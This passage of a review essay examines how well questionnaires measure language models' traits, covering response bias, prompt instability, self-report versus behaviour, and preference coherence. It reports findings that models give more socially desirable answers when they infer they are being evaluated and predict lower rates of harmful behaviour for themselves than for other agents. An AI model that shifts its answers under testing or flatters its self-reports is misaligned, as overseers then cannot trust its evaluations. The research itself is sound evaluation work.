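The pattern held for all ten ways the researchers questioned the models. It can also easily mislead testers. For example, ten statements such as "I admit my mistakes" could give a high alpha for honesty in a group of models that differ only in how readily they choose high numbers.

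### One component behind 45 questionnaires

A response tendency can also appear across questionnaires meant to measure different things. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, emotion, well-being and other subjects. They looked for principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation as possible. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for only 12.0%. Of the 45 scores, 32 had correlations with the first component above .50 in absolute value.

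If these were 45 tests of honesty in different kinds of work, such a component would look like good evidence for a broad trait. Plisiecki and colleagues therefore examined what the statements behind it had in common. Models that scored high on the component were more willing to claim bodily sensations and feelings such as dizziness, trembling and grief. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, their answers to many such statements differed less from one another. A score based on the statements where answers differed less correlated at .86 with the component.

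Three psychology interns who didn't know the hypothesis also rated 300 statements, of which 289 could be matched to the component. Statements about inner life tended to go with high scores on the component and socially desirable statements with low scores. The link with social desirability was stronger. Together, the six properties the interns rated explained only 22.1% of the variation in how closely statements were tied to the component. Response bias may account for some of the rest, because the questionnaire scores captured whatever variation the answers shared. It can't be the whole explanation, since some statements correlated positively with the component and others negatively.

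Models from the same company could score very differently. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, on a scale where the highest score was 8.05. Models evidently vary a lot in their willingness to say "I feel dizzy", and a tester who gave only an empathy questionnaire could easily mistake that willingness for empathy.

Social desirability bias is easier to see in average scores. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.69 out of 5 on conscientiousness and 2.11 on neuroticism, compared with 3.55 and 3.04 for people. Salecha and colleagues documented this bias across models in 2024. According to *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, earlier research found that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 gave more socially desirable answers when they could infer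 that someone was evaluating them, and that the bias was larger in newer models. A newer model may therefore score better because it is better at recognizing tests.

### Rewording, order and repetition

A trait score should not depend on the order of the questions. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested whether it does, using a framework called PERSIST. They collected more than two million responses, mainly from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The questions came from the BFI and a test of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers shuffled the questions into 250 orders and wrote 100 rewordings of each question. In most experiments they removed sampling randomness, so changes in the answers came from changes in the prompt.

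Larger models were steadier, but even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above .3 on the five-point scale. Other changes had mixed effects:

- Rewording added to the variation from reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not clearly in the 19 smaller ones.
- Showing the earlier questions and answers made the four large models steadier and the smaller ones much less steady.
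- Letting models reason before answering mostly made their answers more variable.
- Questions adapted to language models were no steadier. For example, the researchers replaced a statement about saying anything to get one's way with one about putting goals ahead of truth.

The evidence from Tosato and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour. If nine answers each vary independently by .3, their average varies by only .1, while people's Big Five scores typically differ by .7 to .9. Changing the order of the questions may shift several answers together, so the average probably varies by more than .1, but the variation could still be small enough to tell very different models apart. Rewording a questionnaire also doesn't put the model in a new situation.

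*A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models' scores varied more than people's, both when the test was repeated and when its wording changed. Newer models can be quite consistent when the test stays the same. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires five times in Chinese and five times in English. Each model's profiles were so similar across repetitions that the researchers could identify the model from its answers, although switching languages shifted the profiles.

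This is good evidence that the answers are stable over time, but it doesn't show that they reflect traits. Meyer and colleagues found that response biases are stable too, so a model could be recognizable by its bias. Shao and colleagues got no valid answer to 13.32% of the items (37.81% for DeepSeek-V3.2). These gaps were most common for statements about extraversion, emotional stability and group loyalty, so a score based only on the answered items may leave out part of the trait.

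### Scales for sexism, racism and morality

Statements about parties and moods may not suit a language model. Attitude scales partly avoid this problem, because a model can judge a claim about women or fairness without having a body. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established scales of sexism, racism and moral concerns.

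When the researchers reworded the statements, most models were about as consistent as a comparison group of 150 people. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency much more, even though it doesn't change what any option means. Only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on the sexism scale stayed the same, as did 28% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on the racism scale.

The scales related to one another as psychological theory predicts. For example, sexism correlated at .47 with racism, and concern for fairness correlated at −.37 with hostile sexism. With only 17 models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The scales in each pair also use the same method, so a shared way of answering could produce part of the correlation, as it did in Campbell and Fiske's examples. The scores did not match how the models behaved in related tasks, which is a more serious problem for anyone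 who wants to use the scores.

Jung and colleagues decided not to calculate alpha or do a factor analysis. Both require a sample of individuals, and nobody has established what a representative sample of language models would be.

### Do the answers meet the definition of personality?

*LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compares the research on models' Big Five scores with six characteristics of personality traits in people. Human traits are internal, stable over time and consistent across situations. They also differ between individuals, influence behaviour and summarise it usefully. The review concludes that models' answers don't fully show any of these characteristics.

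On several points, the review cites evidence that is mixed rather than negative. Some studies found stable scores over time and others did not. Its conclusion about consistency across situations rests largely on studies that changed the prompt's wording or assigned the model a personality, so it mostly concerns robustness and role-play. It doesn't show whether a model that is honest with customers is also honest about its code. People would also fail a strict test of consistency, since their single acts correlate only weakly across situations. The review's point about individual differences is stronger. If post-training gives nearly every model the same agreeable and calm self-description, a questionnaire can detect little difference between them.

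### Why the findings differ

Reliability depends on who takes the test as well as on the test itself. Serapio-García and colleagues compared characters played by one model, while Meyer and colleagues compared models without personas. In the first design, a response bias can go unnoticed. If a model's answers are half a point too high under every persona, the bias has no variance and doesn't affect any correlation, so the formula would give a bias share of zero.

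The personas also create trait differences that the models may not have by default. When Sühr and colleagues asked models to answer without personas, the answers varied too little for a factor analysis, even with more randomness in the sampling. So a model can play distinct characters coherently even if different models' default scores mostly reflect bias.

Alpha can be high merely because a model gives more favorable answers for some personas than for others on everything. A stricter test checks whether the statements fall into five separate groups, as they do in people. Sühr and colleagues ran this test on 100 questionnaires per model and did not find five clearly separate groups in any of the three models, even with personas. They concluded that the questionnaire lacks measurement invariance between people and models. *Position* (2025), a later paper by much the same group, calls for tests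 designed specifically for AI.

This failure is consistent with part of the favourable study by Serapio-García and colleagues. Both studies tested GPT-3.5, and in the favourable one its different traits correlated at about .56, which makes five distinct traits unlikely. However, the two studies used different personas and questionnaires, and Sühr and colleagues did not test Flan-PaLM 540B, the model that had done best.

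Reverse-worded statements explain only some of the disagreement. Li and colleagues' survey had none, so its high alphas could reflect either an attitude or a tendency to choose high numbers. Serapio-García and colleagues and Meyer and colleagues both used the IPIP-NEO, in which about half the statements are reverse-worded. A preference for high numbers alone would have produced low reliabilities on it, so the coherence of the simulated characters is probably real.

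Balancing positively and negatively worded items doesn't remove social desirability bias. A model that always chooses the more flattering answer will agree with "I admit my mistakes" and disagree with "I blame others for my mistakes", so it gets the same score as an honest model. Testers can distinguish the two only by checking what a model does when it has made a mistake.

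## Whether a model's self-description predicts what it does

If questionnaire scores predicted behaviour, a company could ask a model a few dozen questions instead of building realistic situations for every kind of work. Researchers have tested this by giving models both a questionnaire and tasks that should reflect the same traits. The questionnaire scores mostly don't match behaviour on the tasks, although some of the tests made a match harder to get than it appears.

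### Personality scores and behaviour in tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 post-trained models a Big Five questionnaire and another about self-regulation, which covers self-control and working towards goals. The models ranged from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then did four tasks adapted from experiments with people:

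- *Risk-taking:* The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some earn points and others lose them.
- *Implicit bias:* The model pairs names from different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- *Honesty:* The model answers factual questions, says how confident it is, and later reviews its answers and states its confidence again.
- *Sycophancy:* The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion and can change its answer.

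The honesty task measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy and whether its confidence stays the same on review. Neither requires the model to resist a temptation to lie, so the results don't show whether a model would admit that its software tests failed.

Han and colleagues used research on people to predict the direction of each link between a trait and a task. For example, they predicted that agreeable models would give in to users more often. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, more than chance would normally produce. But only 52% of those ran in the predicted direction, and guessing would get 50%. Some large models did better. In Qwen3 235B, 82% of the links ran in the predicted direction, but the figures for GPT-4o (68%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64%) were too uncertain to rule out guessing.

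The researchers also used prompts to give the models an agreeable or a self-controlled persona. The agreeable persona greatly raised self-reported agreeableness but barely changed sycophancy. In regressions predicting the persona from each score, the coefficients were 3.95 for agreeableness and .03 for sycophancy. Other wordings of the persona gave sycophancy coefficients of up to .32, still far smaller than the effect on self-reports. The self-controlled persona had no reliable effect on risk-taking. So a company that tells its model to be careful can't check whether the instruction worked by asking the model how careful it is.

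### Asking about the behaviour itself

Big Five statements are general and a card game is specific, so the matching principle predicts a weak link between the two even in people. Therefore, in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a Big Five questionnaire with questions about the exact behaviour in each task. They used the same four kinds of task and 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1.

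The specific questions came from Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that what people do depends mainly on what they intend to do. Their intention depends on their attitude to the behaviour, whether they feel others expect it of them, and how much control they think they have over it. The questions name the action and the setting, as in "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47, while Kocielnik and colleagues put the usual limit for broad traits at about .20.

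Each set of specific questions described one of two policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game. The researchers scored the model's behaviour by how well it fitted that policy. They did this for both policies under 27 combinations of system prompt, random seed and temperature (which controls how random the sampling is), giving 54 observations per model for each task. They calculated the correlations separately within each model.

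When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at .40 on average across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, which is within the range for people. The best Big Five trait for each task reached only .06 or .07. Of 88 Big Five correlations, three were statistically significant, and two of those had the wrong sign.

### When the questionnaire is in another conversation

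A company that screens a model with a questionnaire will later deploy it in conversations that don't include the questionnaire, so Kocielnik and colleagues also ran the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. For each task, the table shows the results for the part of the specific questionnaire that best predicted the model's behaviour. The last column shows how similar a model's behaviour in the task was with and without the questionnaire in the same conversation.

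| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one set-up and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The link disappeared for sycophancy, probably because of context priming. A language model's next answer depends on all the earlier text in the conversation, so a questionnaire about independent judgment can act as a mild instruction to be independent. The models almost never gave in to the user after such a questionnaire, but in separate conversations several of them changed their answers 75% to 100% of the time. Their self-reports stayed fairly similar (the two sets correlated at .59), so mainly their behaviour changed. Testing these models in the same conversation as the questionnaire would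 therefore have made them seem much less sycophantic than they were.

For honesty, most of the average correlation remained, but only a few models account for it. In separate conversations, the correlation was .86 or higher in Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, and .15 or lower in seven of the other eight. Across all tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a correlation clearly above zero.

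The link for implicit bias also survived, but it was negative. The more strongly a model endorsed a policy, the less its behaviour fitted that policy. A model would produce this result if it always preferred unbiased judgment to quick intuition in the questionnaire and always gave stereotyped answers in the task. The nearly identical behaviour in the two set-ups fits this explanation. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the models to people who try to suppress a bias and show it anyway, and suggest that safety training has changed what models say more than the associations they make.

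With personas based on 30 different character descriptions, self-reports became more repeatable from one conversation to another, but no model that had lost its overall correlation between self-report and behavior regained it. The correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38.

### Was the comparison fair to broad traits?

A test on single tasks favours specific questions, because a broad score is better suited to predicting a total over many behaviours, as in the earlier example of a trait with four facets. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry and say they wanted to test the close match between questions and tasks. Their results support using specific questions when a tester already knows which behaviour matters, but they don't show how well a Big Five score would predict a model's average behaviour over many tasks.

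Another problem is that the correlations compare each model with itself. In people, a correlation between extraversion and talking shows that extraverts talk more than introverts. Here, each correlation uses 54 observations of one model, which differ only in the settings and the policy. If a model had a perfectly stable level of openness, its score would be the same every time and couldn't correlate with anything. The variation in scores was mostly noise, at least for openness. Repeating the questionnaire under the same settings, without personas, produced openness scores that correlated at .01 with the first set, which makes them too unreliable to predict any behaviour.

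The specific questions had an advantage here because they described two different policies. A model that favours caution will endorse the cautious policy, reject the risky one and play cautiously under all 27 settings. Much of a high correlation could therefore come from counting one preference many times.

The Big Five results are more mixed when models are compared with one another. Models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks, as more neurotic people do, with a standardized coefficient of .63. But models that scored higher on openness showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what the researchers expected. With 11 models and eight such comparisons, these results are too uncertain to show whether Big Five scores can predict how models' behavior differs.

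### Behaviour averaged over many prompts

Questionnaires written for people may also measure the wrong traits in models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about things language models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every question 30 times. One hundred of the questions formed five scales, all with alphas of at least .93, and the same five groups appeared in both halves of the data.

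To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five answers to each from every model. Then 151 people rated a sample of 300 answers on all five traits, and three language models acting as judges rated all 2,500. Each model's behaviour score is therefore an average over many different requests, and the correlations compare models with one another:

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Language-model judges and human ratings |
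|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user and engages) | .18 | .59 |
| Deference (stays in scope and withholds judgment) | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness (is cautious and refuses unclear requests) | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness (is original and opinionated) | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles, disclaimers and offers) | .40 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .51 |

The result for guardedness is the most informative, because human ratings were most reliable for that trait and agreed most closely with the judges' ratings. Models evidently differ in how guarded they are, but their self-reports don't reflect those differences. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

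Verbosity looks like an exception, but with only 25 models the true correlation could be from −.18 to .70. Self-reported verbosity was also nearly unrelated to the number of words a model wrote (.12). The scale has few reverse-worded questions, so response bias may affect it. The average correlation across all five traits is more certain, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. People can do much better, at least on some traits, as trainee psychologists did when rating their own assertiveness in Campbell and Fiske's example.

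On responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated at .53 with ratings by language-model judges but only at .18 with human ratings of the same models. A tester who validated the questionnaire only against other language models would probably have thought this scale worked.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched the questions to the behaviour much more closely. They started with 260 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, kept the 155 that could apply to advice, and reworded each as a claim about the advice a model gives. They then turned each statement into up to 16 dilemmas, in which the model has to recommend one of two actions in its own words. In one dilemma, a cheap trip to Iceland is on sale for five more minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings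 or work schedule. Three people checked that each dilemma tested its statement, and ten others chose the action they preferred.

For each of 25 models, the researchers averaged the self-reports and the recommendations on each trait. For this comparison they used only dilemmas on which people were divided, since a model might depart from its usual advice when one answer is clearly right. Every model rated itself below the middle of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Self-reports were also often poor predictors of how the models ranked on a trait.

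The finding about impulsiveness is weaker than it sounds. The dilemmas were meant to be hard, so recommending the impulsive action in 55% of them is compatible with a general preference for thinking first. Advising a user to book a trip is also different from acting impulsively, as an agent would by deleting a file without checking. The poor ranking is stronger evidence, though the models may have differed too little to rank well. Even where people were evenly divided, ten models from different families agreed on the action at least 83% of the time on average.

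These two studies don't rely on a single task, but neither fully tests a broad human trait. Contreras used new traits and ordinary chat requests, and Taubenfeld and colleagues wrote their dilemmas to match the questions. The closest test of the Big Five is *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), in which self-reported scores had an average absolute correlation of only .11 with patterns in agents' behaviour over many tasks. Specific questions did somewhat better in *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where models correctly picked their own most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. No study seems to have chosen many tasks to represent one Big Five trait, added up each model's behaviour over them and compared the total with its questionnaire score, so the evidence that broad scores predict behaviour poorly is still incomplete.

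### Can a model say where its behaviour changes?

Whether a model's self-description matches its behaviour doesn't show how broad its values are. A model could be honest in every kind of work and still describe itself inaccurately, or it could correctly predict its play in one card game and behave differently with real money. Kocielnik and colleagues' study measured four different tendencies with one task each, so it can't show how broad any of them is.

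Self-reports could still save a lot of work if models could identify where their behaviour changes. A model might report that it is honest with customers but tends to hide failed tests. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this ability with 12 model set-ups and nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. In the sycophancy evaluation, a user disputes a model's correct answers to exam questions in many subjects, and the model must predict how often it will back down in each. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, although its actual rate varied.

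Across all the evaluations, the models' predictions of their own behaviour from a short description of the situation correlated at only .04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to .24. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked how "capable AI agents in general" would behave on the same questions, the answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well (.28). Other models' predictions about themselves correlated with that behaviour at .35. A model's answers also matched its own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models' (.27 against .25).

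So even a correct self-description may come from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. The studies by Han, Kocielnik and Taubenfeld and their colleagues didn't include this control, and some of the agreement they found could also come from that general knowledge. In the evaluations of agents following company rules, up to about 97% of the reliably measurable variation between situations was specific to the model, so similarity between models doesn't fully explain the absence of self-knowledge. Newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour, although the estimate was too uncertain to exclude a small improvement.

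Asking about the model itself did make the answers more flattering. On harmful behaviours, models predicted rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. The average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour much better than any self-report, with a correlation of .53, but it can't show in which situations a particular model is unusual.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about themselves by fine-tuning them on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but not at predicting their behaviour in general. The training also changed how they behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly described their behaviour before training.

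## Experiments that change the situation or the question format

Some researchers put models in several situations and compare what they do. Others keep the situation the same and change the question format, for example from a choice between two options to a rating. Both kinds of experiment are needed because either change can alter a model's answer, but only an effect of the situation is evidence that a value is narrow.

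### Five scenarios for each description

In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) built TRAIT, an early test with varied situations. They started from 71 statements in two human questionnaires, had GPT-4 expand them into 1,600 more specific descriptions, and produced five scenarios for each. One description is of someone who prefers sociable hobbies to solitary ones. In one of its scenarios, a user takes walks to clear their mind, but the walks are less peaceful when friends come along. The model chooses between four pieces of advice, two that suit an extravert and two that suit an introvert.

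A model with a broad trait should usually answer all five scenarios in the same direction. Across eight models, all five answers agreed for only 11.7% of the descriptions of agreeableness and split three to two for 51.9%. Answers about narcissism were more uniform, with all five agreeing for 61.2% of the descriptions and splitting three to two for 16.6%. Lee and colleagues concluded that a model's personality depends heavily on the situation.

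Some of this splitting must come from wording. When the researchers paraphrased TRAIT's Big Five questions, models changed their answers 24.5% of the time. Suppose a model departs from its usual answer with probability *q* each time the wording changes. Two wordings then disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and five wordings split three to two with probability 10*q*²(1 − *q*)². With a disagreement rate of 24.5%, rewording alone would split 15% of the descriptions three to two if *q* is the same for every description, and at most 31% if it varies. If agreeableness is typical of the Big Five in this respect, the scenarios also affected the answers. For narcissism and the two related traits, the disagreement rate was 16.8%, so rewording alone would split between 7% and 21% of the descriptions. The observed 16.6% could therefore be an effect of wording.

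Even if the scenario really does change a model's answers, this may not show that the trait is narrow. A model may sensibly recommend solitary walks to someone who wants peace and a party to someone who is lonely. TRAIT would score these answers as inconsistent extraversion, although one broad aim of helping the user could explain both. Allport made the same objection to Hartshorne and May. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

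### Places and life events

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave four models the short form of the NEO inventory in twelve contexts, of which six were places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six were life events, such as marriage or job loss. In the divorce context, GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism rose by 11.6 points and its extraversion fell by 10.3, on scales from 12 to 60. Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism rose by more than 14.

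The researchers also ran GPT-4o-mini inside AutoGen, a framework for building agents. Its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several places, compared with about 2 points when the model ran on its own. The weights were the same, so the framework or its prompts must have caused the difference.

These shifts are weak evidence about the models' own traits. Each prompt instructed the model to take the context into account, and a language model can't get divorced. Its answers are probably predictions of how a recently divorced person would feel, and they don't show that it would work less carefully for a divorced user.

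One PTCBENCH experiment also gives some evidence on whether individuals keep their order. Yu and colleagues assigned personas to GPT-4o-mini, and its extraversion score averaged 52.5 with highly extraverted personas and 20.9 with introverted ones. The divorce lowered the first average by 3.3 points and raised the second by 0.7, so the personas stayed in the same order, about 28 points apart.

### Assigned personas in different tasks

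Companies often give a model one persona for many kinds of task. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) tested whether five models could maintain an assigned persona across such tasks. The personas included happy people, economists and right-wing libertarians. Under each persona, the models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted. GPT-4o judged which characteristics appeared in the longer texts.

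The researchers measured consistency using entropy, which is 0 if a persona always gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly spread. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, entropy was .07 for happiness, .23 for occupation, .27 for personality and .40 for political views.

However, they calculated entropy separately for each task and then averaged them, so a persona that was left-wing in every essay and right-wing in every chat would count as perfectly consistent. They also treated neutral texts as inconsistent. Political personas scored poorly partly because questions about hobbies or music gave them little reason to mention politics. In Schwartz's theory, values guide action only where they are relevant, so neutral answers to such questions wouldn't count against a value.

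Whether a persona looks consistent can also depend on the measure. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, used the same personality prompts for small talk, a dispute over a refund, a decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. A language model rated the conversations, and its ratings of personas with high and low levels of a trait differed more in small talk and the artwork task than in the other two. But on a count of positive emotional words, agreeable personas scored about 10.3 and disagreeable ones about 4.6 in all four contexts. The researchers suggest that personas adapt to context as people do according to Whole Trait Theory, though the word count shows no sign of this.

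### Situational judgment tests

Employers use situational judgment tests, which describe a realistic problem at work and ask what the applicant would do. *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) developed one for simulated police officers. Experts wrote 20 scenarios, and a language model produced variants that differed in features such as urgency and threat. Each scenario offers six reasonable actions, one for each HEXACO trait. An officer might review the procedure (conscientiousness) or try to calm everyone down (agreeableness).

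For 250 officers and 150 scenarios, the researchers divided the variance in the chosen actions as follows:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | .936 | 38.9% |
| Persona | .090 | 3.75% |
| Everything else | 1.378 | 57.3% |

The 38.9% means that some scenarios led most officers to different actions than other scenarios did. It is weak evidence about consistency, since people also talk more at parties but keep the same order from most to least talkative.

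The persona-by-scenario interaction matters more, but it is included in the remaining 57.3% of the variance along with chance. For example, one officer might be strict about paperwork and gentle with suspects, while a colleague is the reverse. Yost and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder probably includes such patterns. They collected five answers from each officer in each scenario, enough to separate the interaction from chance, but kept only the most common answer. That answer was tied with another in just 5.3% of cases, so most of the remainder is probably interaction. If all of it is, only .090/(.090 + 1.378), or about 6%, of the differences between personas are common to all scenarios. An average over 150 scenarios would still have a generalizability coefficient of .91, so this is another case where the average is dependable even though the tendencies it combines are narrow.

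The percentages are doubtful. The total variance of 2.40 suggests that the researchers calculated it from the codes 0 to 5, which they assigned to the six traits in alphabetical order. If so, switching from honesty-humility (4) to conscientiousness (1) counts as a much larger change than switching from honesty-humility to openness (5), and the percentages depend on the order of the traits.

The study also compares characters rather than models, since most of its results come from one small model, Gemma 3 4B, playing every officer. The 3.75% therefore measures how much a persona prompt changes that model's choices, and two different models could differ by more or less.

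### Safety scores in different set-ups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared actual models. A scaffold is the software around a model that decides what text it receives and what happens to its answers. Gringras gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, four benchmarks that test for social bias, belief in common misconceptions, wrong decisions about when to refuse, and sycophancy. The models answered directly and in three scaffolds:

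- *ReAct:* The model reasons in steps and can use simple tools, such as a calculator.
- *Multi-agent:* A second copy of the model criticizes the answer, and the first may revise it.
- *Map-reduce:* The model splits the task into smaller questions, answers them separately and combines the results.

Across 60,112 scored answers, ReAct and the critic each lowered the rate of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points on average, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. The effects varied widely between models. With map-reduce, the rate of safe answers on the sycophancy questions fell by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4 Maverick.

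Gringras then estimated how well a model's overall safety score would generalize to new benchmarks and scaffolds. The generalizability coefficient was .251, so about a quarter of the variance in models' average scores should carry over to new ones. With twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds, the projected coefficient is .51. But the 95% confidence interval for the .251 estimate runs from 0 to .879, so the overall score could generalize very well or not at all.

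The interval is so wide because the estimate comes from only five models. Gringras had to leave out Gemini 3 Pro because a different version of Gemini had answered its sycophancy questions. The coefficient depends on how much models vary in their general level of safety, and five models are too few to estimate that well. Assuming these levels are normally distributed, their true variance could be anywhere from about a third of the observed variance to eight times the observed variance, even if Gringras had measured each model perfectly. Sixty thousand answers don't narrow this range, because they only measure the same few models more precisely.

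Reasonable changes to the analysis also change the estimate a lot. It is .58 without the sycophancy benchmark, .37 with a method that can include all six models, and .00 with the data before exclusions. The data support Gringras's conclusion that a single safety score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to deploy a model. Gringras does not claim that the true coefficient is low.

A precise low coefficient would also be ambiguous, because the four benchmarks test different values. A model can be truthful without being good at judging when to refuse, so low agreement between the benchmarks might show only that "safety" is a name for several separate traits, each of which could be broad. To test whether honesty is broad, a researcher would need several situations that all call for honesty.

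### Are models' preferences coherent?

Researchers have rarely measured a single value in that way, but they have measured preferences, which are the closest thing to values. A model whose choices follow a value should prefer outcomes that fit it, and if the value is broad, the model should show the same preference wherever the choice comes up.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the best-known case that models have coherent preferences. They described 500 outcomes to 23 models and asked them to choose between pairs. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ (how desirable it is) and a spread σ, and predicts the probability of choosing *A* over *B*:

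$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. A model's preferences count as coherent if one set of utilities predicts its choices well. If a model usually prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, no set of utilities can predict all three preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found high coherence, especially in larger models. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that preferences also stayed coherent after translation into seven languages and changes to the phrasing and option labels.

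In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their models played a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. The researchers attached a penalty to choosing 3, such as shutdown or a loss of computing power, and varied its severity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. They tested eight models with six such consequences and asked each question 50 times at every level. In only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence (10.4%) did the model's willingness to give up points clearly depend on the size of the penalty or reward. In 26 (54.2%), they detected no trade-off.

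The two groups mean different things by "coherent". A model that takes three points whatever the penalty fails Mikaelson and colleagues' test, even though its choices perfectly fit a single utility scale on which points outrank everything else. The prompt told the models that their goal was to maximize points, so an obedient model would ignore the penalty. A missing trade-off may therefore show that the model valued following the instruction more than avoiding the penalty, or that it didn't take the threat seriously.

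Neither result shows how broad a preference is, because Mazeika and colleagues changed the wording and added unrelated text but kept what the model was doing when it chose the same. Trhlik and colleagues had five models choose between outcomes, both without a writing task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or the script of a video blog. In more than 1.2 million choices, the task affected the choices far more than paraphrasing or sampling temperature did. The broad order of the 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region were worth one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

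Trhlik and colleagues provide better evidence of an effect of context than the personality studies do, because they also changed the response format. The general pattern was the same whether the models reasoned at length before choosing or answered with a single token. Still, a model writing a Reddit post may pick whatever suits Reddit's readers, as a hired writer would.

All the models also shared some shifts. In a separate experiment on which countries they favoured, all five leaned more towards the Global South than their own averages when writing for a video blog, and more towards the Global North when given no task. A shift that all models share can leave their ranking unchanged.

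### The same preferences in five formats

Mazeika's and Mikaelson's groups used different models, outcomes and questions, so nobody could tell which of these explained the disagreement. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, therefore kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the format. The 15 outcomes included shutdown, human oversight, criticism, repetitive work and the loss of memory between conversations. Eight models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, answered in five formats:

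- *Forced choice:* The model chooses between two outcomes, as in Mazeika and colleagues' study.
- *Numerical scale:* The model plays Mikaelson and colleagues' game, with the severity given as a number.
- *Verbal scale:* It plays a similar game, with the severity described in words.
- *Exchange rate:* It states how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another.
- *Self-prediction:* It predicts which of two outcomes it would choose.

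Hung repeated every combination five times, which gave 11,400 answers for scoring. Because the formats produce different kinds of score, Hung rescaled each model's scores in each format to the same average and spread. Only the relative standing of the outcomes was left to compare. For the five models with complete data, the variance divides as follows:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
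| Outcome (preferences common to all models and formats) | .1883 | 17.9% |
| Outcome × format | .3124 | 29.7% |
| Model × outcome (a model's own preferences, in any format) | .0279 | 2.7% |
| Model × outcome × format | .1963 | 18.6% |
| Differences between repeated answers | .3279 | 31.1% |

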